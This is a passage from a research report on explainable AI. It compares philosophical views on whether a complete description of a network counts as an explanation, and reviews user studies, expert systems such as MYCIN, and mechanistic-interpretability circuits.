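Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a trace is a formal proof that the network returns this output for this input. The digit network's trace for one image is the same kind of proof, with 26,432 multiplications.

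Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by a list of *explanatory virtues* taken from the philosophy of science. The table gives their verdicts on the trace for the main virtues.

| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | fits the known data | yes |
| Precision | makes narrow predictions that could be wrong | yes |
| Consistency | contains no contradictions | yes |
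| Simplicity | is short, or follows from a short program | no |
| Unification | accounts for many observations together | no |
| Fruitfulness | predicts new cases | no |
| Being hard to vary | gets worse if anyone changes a part of it | no |
| Lawfulness | appeals to general principles about networks | no |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, and the trace lacks all three. For example, it is easy to vary because a small change to a single weight usually doesn't affect how well a network performs. The claim that it isn't fruitful applies better to the trace of one input than to the whole set of weights. Anyone who has the six weights can calculate the output for (1005, 1002), which the three lines above don't give.

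These virtues are difficult to use as criticisms of the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as signs that an explanation is true. This makes sense in physics, where no one can prove a theory, and a simple theory that predicts new results is more likely to be right. But the trace is a proof, so its length is no reason to doubt it. If simplicity still matters here, the obvious reason is that people can't use 26,432 multiplications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves complain that the trace isn't "very concise or illuminating".

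They also give the example of a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything about why. The trace reveals more than that, because it includes every step, but both examples show that being certain of a result is different from understanding it.

### Compression and the zip file

On this view, the trace lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld the idea that people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, a long list of a pendulum's positions can be shortened to one equation and the pendulum's starting conditions. Random noise has no regularities, so it can't be shortened this way, and there is nothing in it to understand.

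For the six-weight network, "it measures how far apart the inputs are" is such an account, and it also makes the network's properties easier to prove. To find out whether the output can exceed 999 when both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, someone could check a million traces or note that two such numbers are never more than 999 apart.

A method called *compact proofs* turns this into a test. It uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network's performance can't fall below a certain level. The explanation does well if the proof is short and the guaranteed level is close to the network's real performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that proofs are shorter and guarantees better when the explanation matches what goes on inside the network, though in 2025 researchers didn't yet know how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. The test needs no human judges, which makes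 it more objective than asking people whether they feel they understand. But the length of a proof for a computer may be a poor guide to how easily a person can follow it.

Compression isn't enough to make a description an explanation. Zip software, for example, replaces repeated stretches of data with short references to earlier copies. A zipped table of those million outputs would be much smaller than the original and would preserve every entry. But a reader who opened the zip file without unpacking it would see gibberish, and unpacking it would only give her the table again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count as explanations only "those compressions that facilitate the understanding of phenomena".

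This is almost the Handbook's wording. Compression seemed to offer a way to tell good explanations from bad ones by length alone, but supporters of that idea have to consider the reader too because of the zip file example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept this elsewhere, writing that the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what she wants to use the explanation for. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more detail than someone who only wants to make a rough change to its behaviour.

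Good explanations also sometimes add length. A reader needed several sentences about what hinge losses mean to make sense of the tulip model's loss of 1.5, and those sentences were far more useful to her than the number.

### Every weight known, and no grasp of the method

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree that compression matters but doubt that it is always possible. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network in its weights and operations. But Lillicrap and Kording write that they don't feel they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog, and that nobody they know does either.

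Two games illustrate the problem. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, no one has found a short set of rules that plays well, although people have long written instruction books. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve a player's game.

Recognising objects may be more like Go, because much of what people know about objects consists of separate facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No one could derive these facts from a general principle. A network that has learned many such facts has to store them, and a short summary of its weights would leave most of them out.

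Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people currently understand networks best through how they learn: the architecture, the cost function, the learning rule and the source of the data. Someone who knows these can change them and often predict the result. They allow that researchers may one day find a good language for describing trained networks, and suggest testing it by whether people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training.

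GPT-6 Astra has since written the weights of a network that plays Breakout. This is a success, but a limited one, because Breakout is a simple game and the network could follow a short plan. It doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object.

Knowing how a network learned also answers a different question from the engineer's. The code that trained the digit network doesn't show why the network mistook this 9 for a 4. The same code, started from different random numbers, might have produced a network that gets this image right.

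Neuroscientists had raised the problem earlier. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers already know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training examples. It also asks whether they could reach that understanding without measuring every detail. If they could, a complete description would be unnecessary for understanding as well as insufficient.

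### Aiming at understanding instead

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts the traditional theories of explanation and reaches the opposite conclusion to Erasmus and colleagues. He thinks these theories don't apply to black-box models, so researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanations in the traditional sense.

Páez's main reason is that an explanation has to be true. On the traditional theories, someone who explains a decision has to know its real causes or the laws behind it, and he argues that black-box models make this impossible. He points out that training involves randomness and that we can't trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers.

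Erasmus and colleagues have the stronger argument. The randomness mostly affects how training produces the weights. After training, a network like the digit classifier does the same calculation every time it receives the same image, and anyone with the file can record every step. Páez writes that examining all the weights won't let people *understand* a particular decision. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that no true account of the decision exists.

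His other reasons don't depend on this claim. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't supposed to become a computer scientist, so her needs differ from an engineer's. She also has to decide whether to act on the model's advice. An accurate model and a clear explanation may not settle this, because the decision also depends on the stakes and how much risk she is willing to take.

Páez gives examples of things that help people understand without being explanations in the traditional sense. A mechanical model of the solar system can show why a planet sometimes seems to move backwards in the sky, even to someone who couldn't put the reason into words. An underground map changes the distances between stations to make it easier to read, but it has to show the right lines and interchanges. He recommends using simple models to stand in for a neural network in a similar way, provided their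 makers are completely open about where the models fail.

Páez doesn't accept just any feeling of insight, however. Someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth may know why it is warming but not understand why, because she can't say what would happen after a massive volcanic eruption. Similarly, he argues that understanding one of a model's decisions requires some grasp of how the whole model works. A user who only changes inputs and watches the outputs learns a few patterns but can't be sure they will hold in other cases.

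Páez also objects that the word "explanation" no longer has a definite meaning if it is used for anything that makes a model easier to understand. The objection applies to the Handbook, whose definition covers glossaries, diagrams and bird guidebooks.

### Readable rules without their reasons

So far, the complete description has been too long or too obscure for people to use. But a description can be short, true and in plain English and still leave out what a reader needs, as an older kind of AI called *expert systems* shows. These programs applied rules that specialists had helped to write. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics.

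MYCIN could show its rules to the doctor using it. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this began as a way to find bugs. Edward Shortliffe, who developed the program, had added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule MYCIN was working on. His colleagues noticed that the same rule, translated into English, would also give a doctor a partial justification for the question MYCIN had just asked.

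The rules turned out to be much less useful for teaching. The computer scientist William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and wrote in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. One rule, for example, was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing teeth and bones and can permanently discolour the teeth. A student needs to know this to see that a doctor might break the rule if nothing else would save a child's life.

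Clancey found that the rules also depended on knowledge that MYCIN didn't represent, such as how medical concepts relate to one another and what strategy a doctor follows. Some of this knowledge was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. MYCIN checked the conditions in that order, but it had no record of why the rule's author had chosen it, and a student couldn't tell from reading the rule.

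In 1983, the computer scientist William Swartout presented XPLAIN, a system meant to keep such reasons. It dealt with digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous if the dose is too high. Swartout gave XPLAIN medical facts about causes and general principles of treatment. XPLAIN generated the advice program from these and recorded how each part followed from them. When the program lowered a dose because a patient had too much calcium in her blood, it could therefore add that calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely.

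This remedy doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. The doctors who helped write MYCIN's rules knew the reasons missing from the program, so someone could ask them. But no one chose the digit network's weights, so there is no one to ask why they have the values they do.

Clancey later became more cautious about what such reasons achieve. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of them as objective proof that a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead describes them as accounts given after the fact, which help people see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but writes that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

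MYCIN is a problem for the idea that an explanation only needs to become easier to understand. The tetracycline rule was already easy to understand, but the student needed a fact that no rewording of the rule would have supplied. Erasmus and colleagues could fairly reply that the rule does explain why MYCIN rejected the drug, and that the student was asking why doctors should avoid it. But a developer who offers the rule as the explanation still hasn't answered the student's question.

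### The word, and what people should receive

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of the word "explanation". Everyone involved agrees that a printout of the digit network is accurate and that most people would learn little from it.

| | Is the full description an explanation? | What should people receive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasmus and colleagues | yes | a more understandable explanation made from it |
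| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | yes, but a poor one | a short account of what the network has learned |
| Páez | not of a black-box model's decisions | whatever gives an objective understanding, such as a simpler model |
| The Handbook | only if it helps someone understand | a description that helps |

If Erasmus and colleagues and the Handbook agreed to call the printout a complete description, they would have little left to argue about. The wording can still matter in practice. If every network is explainable by definition, a company that promises an "explainable" system has promised nothing. This report calls the printout a description, which keeps the word "explanation" available for something a buyer or a patient might want.

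Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used. Páez would give people a simplified model that is partly false, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an account that matches the steps the network takes. Lillicrap and Kording would teach people how the network learned. Clancey's students needed medical facts that weren't in the program. These proposals suit different questions, so a patient and an engineer could reasonably want different ones.

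All of them also need some way to tell whether a person has understood. Erasmus and colleagues admit that judging whether an interpretation has succeeded requires first deciding what makes an explanation understandable, and they leave that question to psychology and the social sciences. Calling the printout an explanation therefore doesn't avoid the Handbook's hardest problem, finding out what helps people understand.

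## What tests with people show about understanding

If an explanation has to help people understand, researchers can test whether it does by showing it to people, but most don't. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 XAI papers and preprints. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported testing a method on people.

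The true share is probably higher, because the search used a short list of phrases that left out "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested a method with users. By any of these figures, most papers offer no evidence that anyone understood a model better.

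The tests researchers did run were often weak. Some papers only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. Others had them choose between the new method and an alternative with obvious mistakes. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

Automatic tests are cheaper than tests with people. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use tests without people, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Such tests can measure, for example, how short an explanation is or how well it matches the model. People are poor judges of that match, but Dembinsky and colleagues still call tests with people the gold standard for finding out whether an explanation helps anyone.

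### Ways to measure understanding

Researchers mostly use four measures, which the table applies to the network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Measure | What a person does | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward simulation | predicts the network's answer for a new image | she has learned some pattern in its answers | that she knows why it gives them |
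| Counterfactual simulation | sees an image and the network's answer, then predicts the answer after someone changes a stroke | she knows what some changes would do | that she could predict other changes |
| Spotting errors | says when the network is wrong | she can avoid relying on a wrong answer | that she understands the network, since she may simply read the digit herself |
| Self-report | rates how well she understands | she is satisfied | that she is right |

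Forward simulation tests need careful design because people can predict a model's output without understanding the model. The digit network is nearly always right, so a person who ignored the explanation and read the digits would predict its answers almost perfectly. Explanations can also reveal the answer. LIME's output normally includes the model's predicted probability, so someone who sees that output for the image she is being tested on can read the model's answer instead of predicting it.

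Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with both problems. They used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, and in the forward test they explained one set of cases and asked people to predict the model's answers on another. They also tested the same people before showing them any explanations. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether people learned from the explanations or from seeing examples of the model's answers.

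### People who could see the weights

The experiments closest to a test of bare description are older. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people in the United States to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. The simplest version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

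A second version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each version, one group saw the model's weights and another saw only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen nearly all the apartments so that the two versions gave the same price after rounding. The four groups with a model therefore differed only in how it was presented.

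The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practicing on ten apartments, each participant went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The paper's 2021 version gives the average errors for the ten of the twelve apartments that were ordinary.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
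| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights shown, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Weights shown, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Weights hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Weights hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw eight were the worst, slightly worse even than people who saw no weights. Everyone who saw the weights had all the numbers on the screen to work out the prediction with a calculator. But people with this complete description of the model were still off by $261,000 on average.

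Seeing the weights didn't improve people's own estimates. The model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments, so following it more closely would have made their estimates better. But people who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a serious mistake by the model, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a tiny apartment. One apartment, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, which was surely far too high. Average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who couldn't. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with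 a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worst.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected that people who understood the model better might find its mistakes more easily, though they also thought such people might follow it more. They ran three further experiments to find out what had happened:

- The second, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same.
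- In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model and could then revise their estimates. Those who saw the weights were now no worse at correcting the mistakes.
- The fourth had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse. With it, there was no significant difference.

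Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd apartment because the weights gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment fits this explanation well, since a reminder to look at the apartment removed the difference.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

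Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Again, there was no significant difference in this measure between the model with two visible weights and the eight-feature black box. Whether the advice came from a "model" or a "human expert" also made no difference.

In a small pilot for this experiment, people who had seen two weights gave first estimates that were closer to the model's prediction, before they had seen it. They had apparently learned the rule and begun to price apartments as the model did. This is good evidence that they understood the model, but pricing apartments its way may also have made them more likely to repeat its mistakes. People can't tell when a model is wrong just from knowing how it works. In this case, they also needed some knowledge of apartments.

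Applied to the Handbook by Palacio and colleagues, the results mean that weights can be an explanation or a mere description, depending on how many there are. Two weights made the model easier to predict, but eight apparently didn't. Even two weights didn't help people judge when to ignore the model, so whether weights "facilitate understanding" also depends on what a person is trying to understand.

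Participants in these experiments also got more than a list of weights. The instructions explained in plain English that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and subtracted a fixed amount at the end. People who had seen only the numbers would probably have done worse. The experiments also tested just one linear model with lay users. A data scientist might have found eight weights easy to use, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they themselves found the model's weakness by looking at its weights.

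### Which methods helped people predict a model

Hase and Bansal tested methods for explaining two neural networks. Seeing the networks' weights would not have helped participants. One network judged whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other used census-style data about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME scored a few words or facts. Anchors gave a rule that was almost always enough for the prediction. A "decision boundary" method showed a series of small edits that ended in a different prediction. A "prototype" method showed the most similar example from a stored set, which required them to build a separate network that classified by similarity. The fifth kind combined the other four.

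The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an altered version of a case, first without and then with an explanation of the original.

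Across 2,166 answers, only two results were clear. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, though the true gain could plausibly be 2 to 20 points. The prototype method raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points. Neither any single method nor the combination of all four clearly helped people predict the network's output on film reviews.

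These successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass their test by luck even if no explanation had any effect. They also had so few participants that they could have missed real benefits. Still, the study shows that people can't assume a method is useful, even if it is popular.

One of the film reviews suggests why an explanation may help in one case and fail in another. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version changed "sucks" to "bothers" and "has" to "looks". LIME had given positive scores to "funny" and "moment", which the altered version kept, so a reader could work out that the prediction would probably stay the same. Five of six answers were right after people saw the LIME or prototype explanation, up from three of six before.

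For another review, Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive prediction. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule didn't apply and couldn't help people predict the result. The same would be true of the sufficient conditions that Rocha Filho and colleagues calculate for support vector machines. They can be exactly right about the original prediction and still leave a person unable to predict what a change would do.

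Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict whether participants would get the altered case right. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. On the income data, the combined explanation had an average rating of 5.1, one of the highest, but raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

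### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of things much simpler than neural networks, as the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account of how it works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

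People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This weakens the case for relying on self-report in XAI, because how a model arrives at its answer is a question about a mechanism.

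Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general. The usual account is that they discover specific gaps in what they know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) tested this account in three experiments. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also gave lower ratings of their knowledge of how snow forms, which a gap in their knowledge of zippers can't explain. The lower rating people give after attempting an explanation is therefore not an exact measure of what they know either.

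The ambiguity of the word "understand" adds to the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect her phone, not how radio waves work. A loan officer who agrees that she "understands how the AI works" may likewise mean she knows which button to press and what the colours stand for.

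Asking an AI for explanations could make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source.

Trout's objection to the feeling of understanding fits these findings. Self-reports can still be useful, since a developer may need to know whether users are satisfied or confused. But a high rating is very weak evidence that a heatmap has explained anything.

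### Correct heatmaps, and people who couldn't use them

The best recent experiment tests whether explanations that are more faithful to the model also help people more, an assumption behind many of the 41 groups of automatic tests. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would assign each curve to class A or class B. One stretch of each curve decided the class, with a peak for A and a valley for B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily find the important stretch by eye.

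Baer and colleagues gave participants a heatmap showing where to look. For one group, it covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. They used a rule they had written themselves instead of an actual AI, so they knew exactly how correct each heatmap was, which nobody knows for a real network.

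Each person had 20 practice curves, with the AI's answer shown after each, and then 20 test curves without answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

People did worse with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with perfect ones, but lowering correctness below 70% had no further effect. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. A small improvement in a method's score on an automatic test may therefore make no difference to users, especially if the method is already very good or very bad.

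The average score for perfect heatmaps combines two very different groups. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, while many others did little better than chance. The heatmaps were equally true for everyone, and the task and instructions were the same. Under the Handbook's revised definition, the heatmaps were apparently explanations for some people and descriptions for the rest.

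One reason may be that the heatmap showed where the important stretch was but not what to look for there. People had to work out the difference between a peak and a valley for themselves. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 mentioned only the highlighted areas and said nothing about the curve. They could see which part mattered but not how, like someone who knows that a bank's model uses her age but not whether her age counted for or against her.

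People who predicted well didn't always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have learned to recognise the shape without being able to describe it, and others may have found a trick that worked on these curves. Baer and colleagues can't tell which, and they accept, as Barbiero and colleagues had argued in theory, that understanding involves more than correct predictions.

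Self-reports were again a poor measure of understanding. With heatmaps that were only 55% correct, people's predictions were close to chance, but 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and mostly almost none otherwise. Hase and Bansal had found no relationship, but they used real methods whose correctness was unknown, so the two results may not conflict. If so, ratings are least useful when explanations are faulty and could mislead people.

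Every group in the experiment saw some kind of heatmap, so the results can't show how well people would have done without one. The AI was also never wrong, whereas a real model may follow a bad rule. People given a correct explanation of that model would have to learn the rule and also notice that it is bad. The apartment experiments suggest that noticing can be harder than learning the rule.

### Whether recent reviews agree

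*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies that test explanations on people who aren't experts. In several of them, explanations didn't significantly improve how well people did a task. In one, people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone, but explaining individual predictions didn't help them significantly more than showing how confident the model was. The review also cites a 2024 survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

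In the experiments described here, too, explanations sometimes help, but the benefit depends on the task, the format and the person, and no method works everywhere. The experiments also show that people's ratings are a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

Many studies measure how often a person and an AI reach the right answer together, which is different from how well the person understands the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites an experiment in which misleading explanations made people worse at identifying birds. They may have misunderstood the AI, or just trusted it too much or too little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, has the same limit. It includes ten studies in which people were told how well they were doing, on tasks from predicting reoffending to screening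 baggage, some with explanations and some without. Combining such results can show whether explanations improve decisions, but people can make better decisions without understanding the model, for example by learning to rely on it more. The apartment experiments show that people can also understand a model better without making better decisions.

### Lists of scores and stories

Some researchers think explanations fail because they are lists. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish a *description*, which lists the features behind a prediction, from a *narrative*, which connects them in a story about why the model made that prediction. They use "description" more narrowly than this report does, for one style of text.

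The example is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow €3,632 for a car. The model predicts that she is a good credit risk. SHAP gives the loan amount a score of +0.13, her age −0.12, renting −0.04, and the car and her sex −0.03 each. The description puts these scores into sentences, one after another. The narrative says that the loan amount counted against her, that her age helped her most, and that the smaller factors also helped.

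The narrative is easier to follow, partly because it includes the fact that a positive score in this model pushes towards *bad* credit risk. The description leaves this out, so someone who read only that the model predicts "good credit risk" and that the amount contributed +0.13 would probably think the amount had helped her. Adding one sentence about the sign to the description would fix this. A fair experiment would have to compare the narrative with a description that includes that sentence, since otherwise nobody could tell whether people had benefited from the story or from knowing what the sign means.

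The narrative also adds a sequence of steps that isn't in the scores. In it, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount" and then builds on that with the other features. SHAP averages over different orders, so its scores don't show that the model considered one feature before another. A reader may well remember the narrative better than the list of scores, including the made-up sequence.

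Cedro and Martens expect narratives to help because of four properties: a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and varied vocabulary. They propose seven automatic measures of these. One uses *perplexity*, a number that is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

continuous structure rate = (perplexity of the shuffled text − perplexity of the original) / perplexity of the original

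If shuffling a text's sentences raises its perplexity from 20 to 30, the rate is 0.5. Shuffling should harm a story more than a list. On six datasets, the seven measures distinguished descriptions from narratives more reliably than standard measures of text quality did. Some of the standard measures gave equally good or better scores to empty, repetitive text.

But these measures apply to the text, not to its readers. An invented story about the loan could also have a high continuous structure rate. Cedro and Martens list earlier studies with people, several of which asked how convincing, satisfying or easy to understand an explanation was. These are mostly self-reports, and a good story seems especially likely to do well on them whether or not it is true. Testing whether narratives help people understand would require something like Hase and Bansal's design, in which the same people predict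 the model's decisions before and after reading.

### Language models in place of readers

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and because these explanations are nearly always fluent, good tests are more urgent. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarizes two studies of such explanations. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that models don't explain themselves consistently when the input changes. For example, a model might give a reason for one answer, then answer a similar question in a way that doesn't fit that reason. Limpijankit and colleagues reported in 2025 that explanations helped more with predicting a model on tasks that need skill than on those that need knowledge.

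Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use a second language model, instead of people, to predict the first model's output. *ConSim* does this for concept-based explanations. The second model is given a description of the task and examples with the first model's predictions, then predicts the first model's output for new examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains a separate predictor for each type of explanation and compares how well they predict.

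The second approach relies on earlier findings that such scores correlate with people's judgments of how useful an explanation is. Even if they do, people's judgments are a doubtful standard, because participants' ratings had little to do with their accuracy in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Baer and colleagues.

A more basic problem, raised in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, is that a language model that can solve the task itself may predict the other model's answer without using the explanation, just as a person could predict the digit network's answers by reading the digits. Comparing the language model's accuracy with and without the explanation helps, but if the stand-in already predicts almost perfectly without it, its accuracy can't improve much, even if the explanation would help a person a great deal.

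Conversely, a language model may be able to use a description that people can't, as GPT-6 Astra did with the weights of the Breakout network. The list of weights might pass as an excellent explanation if Astra were the reader, but it would still be only a description to a person.

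## Whether accounts of a model's inner parts explain its behaviour

LIME, SHAP and Anchors use only a model's inputs and outputs to identify what it responds to. *Mechanistic interpretability* examines the parts inside the network that produce a behaviour and how they work together. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, to show why this can help. CLIP is easily fooled by written labels, and classifies an apple as a phone if a note reading "phone" is stuck on it. A heatmap that highlighted the note wouldn't explain why CLIP relies on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made such mistakes easy to explain and predict.

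In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected neurons by hand found some that tracked quotation marks and brackets, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A recent OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), examined the same two kinds of symbol in much more detail. The researchers trained small language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of text), on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero (in the sparsest models, all but about one in 1,000), so each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the parts of the models behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens.

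### Naming what a neuron responds to

One task is to close quoted text in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues found two neurons in an early layer that matter for this task. One, which they call a "quote detector", is active on both kinds of opening mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.

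These names describe when the neurons are active. From the names alone, nobody can tell whether either neuron affects what the model writes.

A label for part of a model can also be wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) used AI to suggest labels for each neuron in image-recognition networks, based on the images that activated it most. The labels suggested for one neuron included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They then used an image generator to make new pictures of each and showed these to the network. The neuron's activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coats, so the beard label was probably a mistake, even though it came from images that had activated the neuron.

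On a larger network, labels from this method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of the improvement presumably comes from discarding labels that fail the test. But even a label that passes is only a description, because some neurons contribute nothing to a network's decisions, as Ji and colleagues point out.

### Tracing a circuit

Gao and colleagues *pruned* the model to find out which parts matter. They searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when the activations of all other parts were fixed at their average values. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

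The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry numbers between layers) and nine connections. The quote detector flags where the quotation began, and the classifier records which kind of quotation mark opened it. A later *attention head*, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, finds the flagged position and copies the kind of mark. The model then writes the matching closing mark.

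A second circuit closes lists. A Python list such as `[4, 7]` needs one closing bracket, but a list inside a list, such as `[[4, 7]]`, needs two. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections, and works in three steps:

1. Each open bracket produces a signal.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If it is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

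Suppose an open bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 with one open bracket and 0.2 with two, so a threshold of 0.15 would distinguish the two lists.

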